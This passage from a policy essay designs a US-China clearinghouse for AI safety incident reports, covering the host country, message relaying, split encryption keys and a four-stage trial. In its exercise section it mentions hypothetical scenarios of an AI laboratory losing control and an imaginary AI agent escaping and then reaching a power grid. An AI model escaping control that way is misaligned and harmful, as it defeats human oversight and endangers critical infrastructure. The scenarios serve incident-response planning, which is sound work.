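If a scandal closed the clearinghouse, the value of the lost service would be at most V. For the total loss to reach 5V, at least 4V would have to come from harm to others, such as depositors facing lawsuits or hospitals running software with a flaw that attackers had just learned about. A list of unfixed flaws could do that much damage, but a seven-field report that names nobody probably couldn't. It may therefore be easier to limit what the clearinghouse stores than to find a safer host.

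The last row of the table supports the fixed deletion dates suggested for the host agreement. In this example, keeping the files for another five years nearly halves the threshold and adds no benefit.

### Dividing the work between places

If no single host does everything well, the founders could combine two. The most natural pairing is to hold meetings in Singapore, which has already brought American and Chinese companies together, and keep files in Switzerland, where the law offers some private bodies immunity. Estonia already stores backup copies of government data, including its land registry, in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable. That precedent is limited, though, because the agreement is between two governments and Luxembourg had little reason to want the data.

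The pairing has a weakness if engineers open reports from the Swiss server at meetings in Singapore, because the police there could seize their laptops and question them. The founders would then need immunity in both countries, and two host agreements would take longer to negotiate than one. The division works better if engineers discuss only safety methods and published summaries in Singapore, while the staff in Switzerland handle the reports. The laboratories could also keep meeting in Singapore if Switzerland adopted sanctions that interrupted the exchange of files.

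A Singapore office of an international body is less useful than it looks. INTERPOL's Singapore office shows that this can work, but Singapore's immunities statute is written for organizations whose members are governments, including Singapore's. The UN fits that description, but Washington would object to a UN office. Singapore is not a member of the OECD. A Swiss foundation with immunity in Geneva would still be a private body under Singaporean law, so its Singapore office would have the same difficulty getting immunity as an association founded there.

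The host could also relay messages without keeping them. The laboratory in San Francisco would encrypt a report on its own computer so that only the chosen recipients could read it. The host's server would check that the sender was a member, remove the sender's address, forward the report and delete its copy once the recipients confirmed receipt. A prosecutor who seized the server would find at most a few messages in transit, which the host couldn't read.

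This nearly solves the problem of compelled disclosure at the host, but the host loses most of its usefulness. Its staff can't check whether a report is plausible or notice that the plain-language account reveals a company's name. Engineers can't search old reports for a similar fault. A court might also order the relay to start recording who writes to whom, which could be enough to identify a laboratory. The recipients also still have their copies. A proposal for the UN's directory of cyber contacts would require the contacts involved to agree before anyone passed information to third parties, according to Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals*. A relay could adopt that rule but couldn't know whether recipients obeyed it.

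Relaying makes the most sense for attack details, because they are dangerous to keep and recipients can check them by trying the attacks. Having staff read the reports is more useful for ordinary incidents. One clearinghouse could offer both services, as long as it never let a relayed report enter the archive.

### Splitting the encryption key

The earlier suggestion was to store the reports in an archive that opens only with two keys, one held by an American staff member and one by a Chinese staff member. Whether it is sensible to give the host a third key, in case one is lost, depends on how many of the three are needed to open a file.

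Cryptographers can split one key into several shares and choose how many shares will recover it. In the method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Many lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the key. Two holders can draw the line and read off the answer. To require three holders, the method uses a curve that takes three points to fix. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, which ensures that a single share gives no hint at all.)

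If any two of the three shares can open the archive, losing one share doesn't lock it. But the host and the American staff member could then open a Hangzhou laboratory's report without any Chinese employee knowing, and the host and the Chinese staff member could do the same to a laboratory in San Francisco. A government that had its own staff member's cooperation would only need to pressure the host to read the other country's reports.

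Requiring all three shares prevents this, but it lets any holder block access, on purpose or by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee permanently lost his share, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to hold the election again (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the second election, it required only two of the three shares. That rule is more reasonable for a learned society than for a clearinghouse, because the society's trustees don't represent rival governments.

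It seems better to give the host no share and to keep requiring one American and one Chinese share, with a spare copy of each held by a colleague of the same nationality in another building. Losing one device would then not lock the archive. The archive would still be locked if a government called all its staff home, but depositors would have their originals and recipients their copies, so the clearinghouse would mainly lose the ability to answer questions about old cases.

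A split key cannot protect a report after the two employees have opened it, since either of them could photograph the screen. The staff should therefore open as few files as possible and log each time they open one.

### A trial in four stages

Both governments and the laboratories would have to trust much of this without being able to verify it, so the clearinghouse should start with information that none of them would mind having leaked. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk. Before each stage, the participants should agree on the signs that would make them stop, because people who have spent a year building something are bad at recognizing those signs.

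The trial starts with a contact list. Each laboratory names a duty engineer and a deputy who can answer a technical warning at any hour. The list contains no secrets that would require a host agreement, so this stage doesn't need a host. UN expert groups recommended a similar directory of government contacts for cyberattacks in 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. That directory opened only in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* reports that more than 120 countries have since named contacts. A dozen laboratories could set up their list in weeks, once their lawyers agreed.

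Contact lists go out of date quickly. UNIDIR (2023) found that a few organizations with such lists run "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message. The clearinghouse could send a test message every month, including during Thanksgiving and the Chinese New Year. A missed message at three in the morning is a staffing problem, but if every laboratory in one country stops answering on the same day, a government has probably told them to stop, and the trial should stop until someone finds out why. It should also stop if officials replace the engineers on the list, because the laboratories would then be writing to a ministry.

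Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A one-sentence statement from them that neither government objects to the list would be enough for this stage. But the tariff truce may depend on the same meeting, AsiaOne notes, so the laboratories would be unwise to make the list part of any tariff deal.

The next stage is a simulated incident, in which a laboratory files a seven-field report about a fictional model. Organizers can learn from recent exercises. UNICC, the UN's computing centre, ran one in Geneva on 6 May 2026 that combined disrupted operations, misinformation and legal problems (UNICC, 2026). *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. That ambiguity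 is worth copying because a real report would probably arrive before anyone was sure what had happened.

The exercise should test at least four things:

- whether an engineer in Hangzhou can find the planted fault in a test system using only the seven fields
- whether staff notice a company secret that the organizers have hidden in the plain-language account
- whether the host's officials turn away a mock court order for the report
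- whether participants notice when the case has become too serious for laboratories and belongs in the bilateral incident channel.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. This is a starting point for deciding when to hand an incident over to governments. An exercise could test this handover by having an imaginary AI agent escape harmlessly at first, then reach a power grid on the second day.

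The founders could run the exercise in both Singapore and Geneva before choosing between them. A host shouldn't receive real reports if its police would comply with the mock order or its foreign ministry won't say in writing what it would do. If the staff miss the hidden secret, they can improve their checks and try again.

It would be more worrying if participants stopped discussing the fault and started arguing about chips. Something similar happened at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* adds that unrelated issues have derailed other attempts. Engineers may behave differently from diplomats, but participants who can't stay on the subject during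 an imaginary incident won't manage to during a real one.

Low-risk reports come third, and the clearinghouse needs a host from this stage on. Laboratories would first exchange safety methods and then seven-field reports about faults they have already repaired. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. A report that raises any of these concerns should wait. Kyle Chan also thought cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

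The founders should not demand one Chinese report for every American one. Brookings recommends that the governments' technical exchange be a regular process rather than a negotiation in which one side gives something up for each thing it receives, and the same reasoning applies to laboratories. The founders should instead measure whether recipients use the reports. Each recipient could tell the clearinghouse, without giving details, whether it looked for the fault and whether it found it. After a year, the founders would know roughly how much good the service was doing, which is V in the calculation above.

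The trial should stop at this stage if a report turns up in a lawsuit, a newspaper or an enforcement case, or if either government demands an original. It should also stop if, after a year, one country's laboratories have filed nothing but material they had already published. Even if their lawyers are only being cautious, the other country's laboratories won't keep filing for long.

The founders would learn little about the risk of compelled disclosure from one year without any. Even if the risk were 2 per cent a year, any given year would have a 98 per cent chance of passing without a disclosure. It would take nearly 150 years without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk was below 2 per cent. The founders therefore can't use a successful trial as a reason to skip the immunity negotiations.

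The clearinghouse should begin accepting sensitive reports last, such as those that name a laboratory or describe a flaw that has not been fixed. It should accept them only after the host agreement is in force in domestic law, the American and Chinese agencies have given written permission, and engineers from both countries have inspected the encryption. Exact attack steps should go only through the relay.

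At this stage the clearinghouse should respond to warning signs before any file is lost. It should stop taking sensitive reports if the access log shows an unexplained opening, if a government recalls its keyholders, or if the host invokes a security exception to ask about a case. It should also stop if a laboratory is threatened over something it filed, even if the threat is never carried out.

After a stop, the clearinghouse could stay open, delete the sensitive files on their normal schedule, go back to exchanging reports without names, and keep sending the monthly test message. If the test message also goes unanswered, the exit clauses in the host agreement apply.
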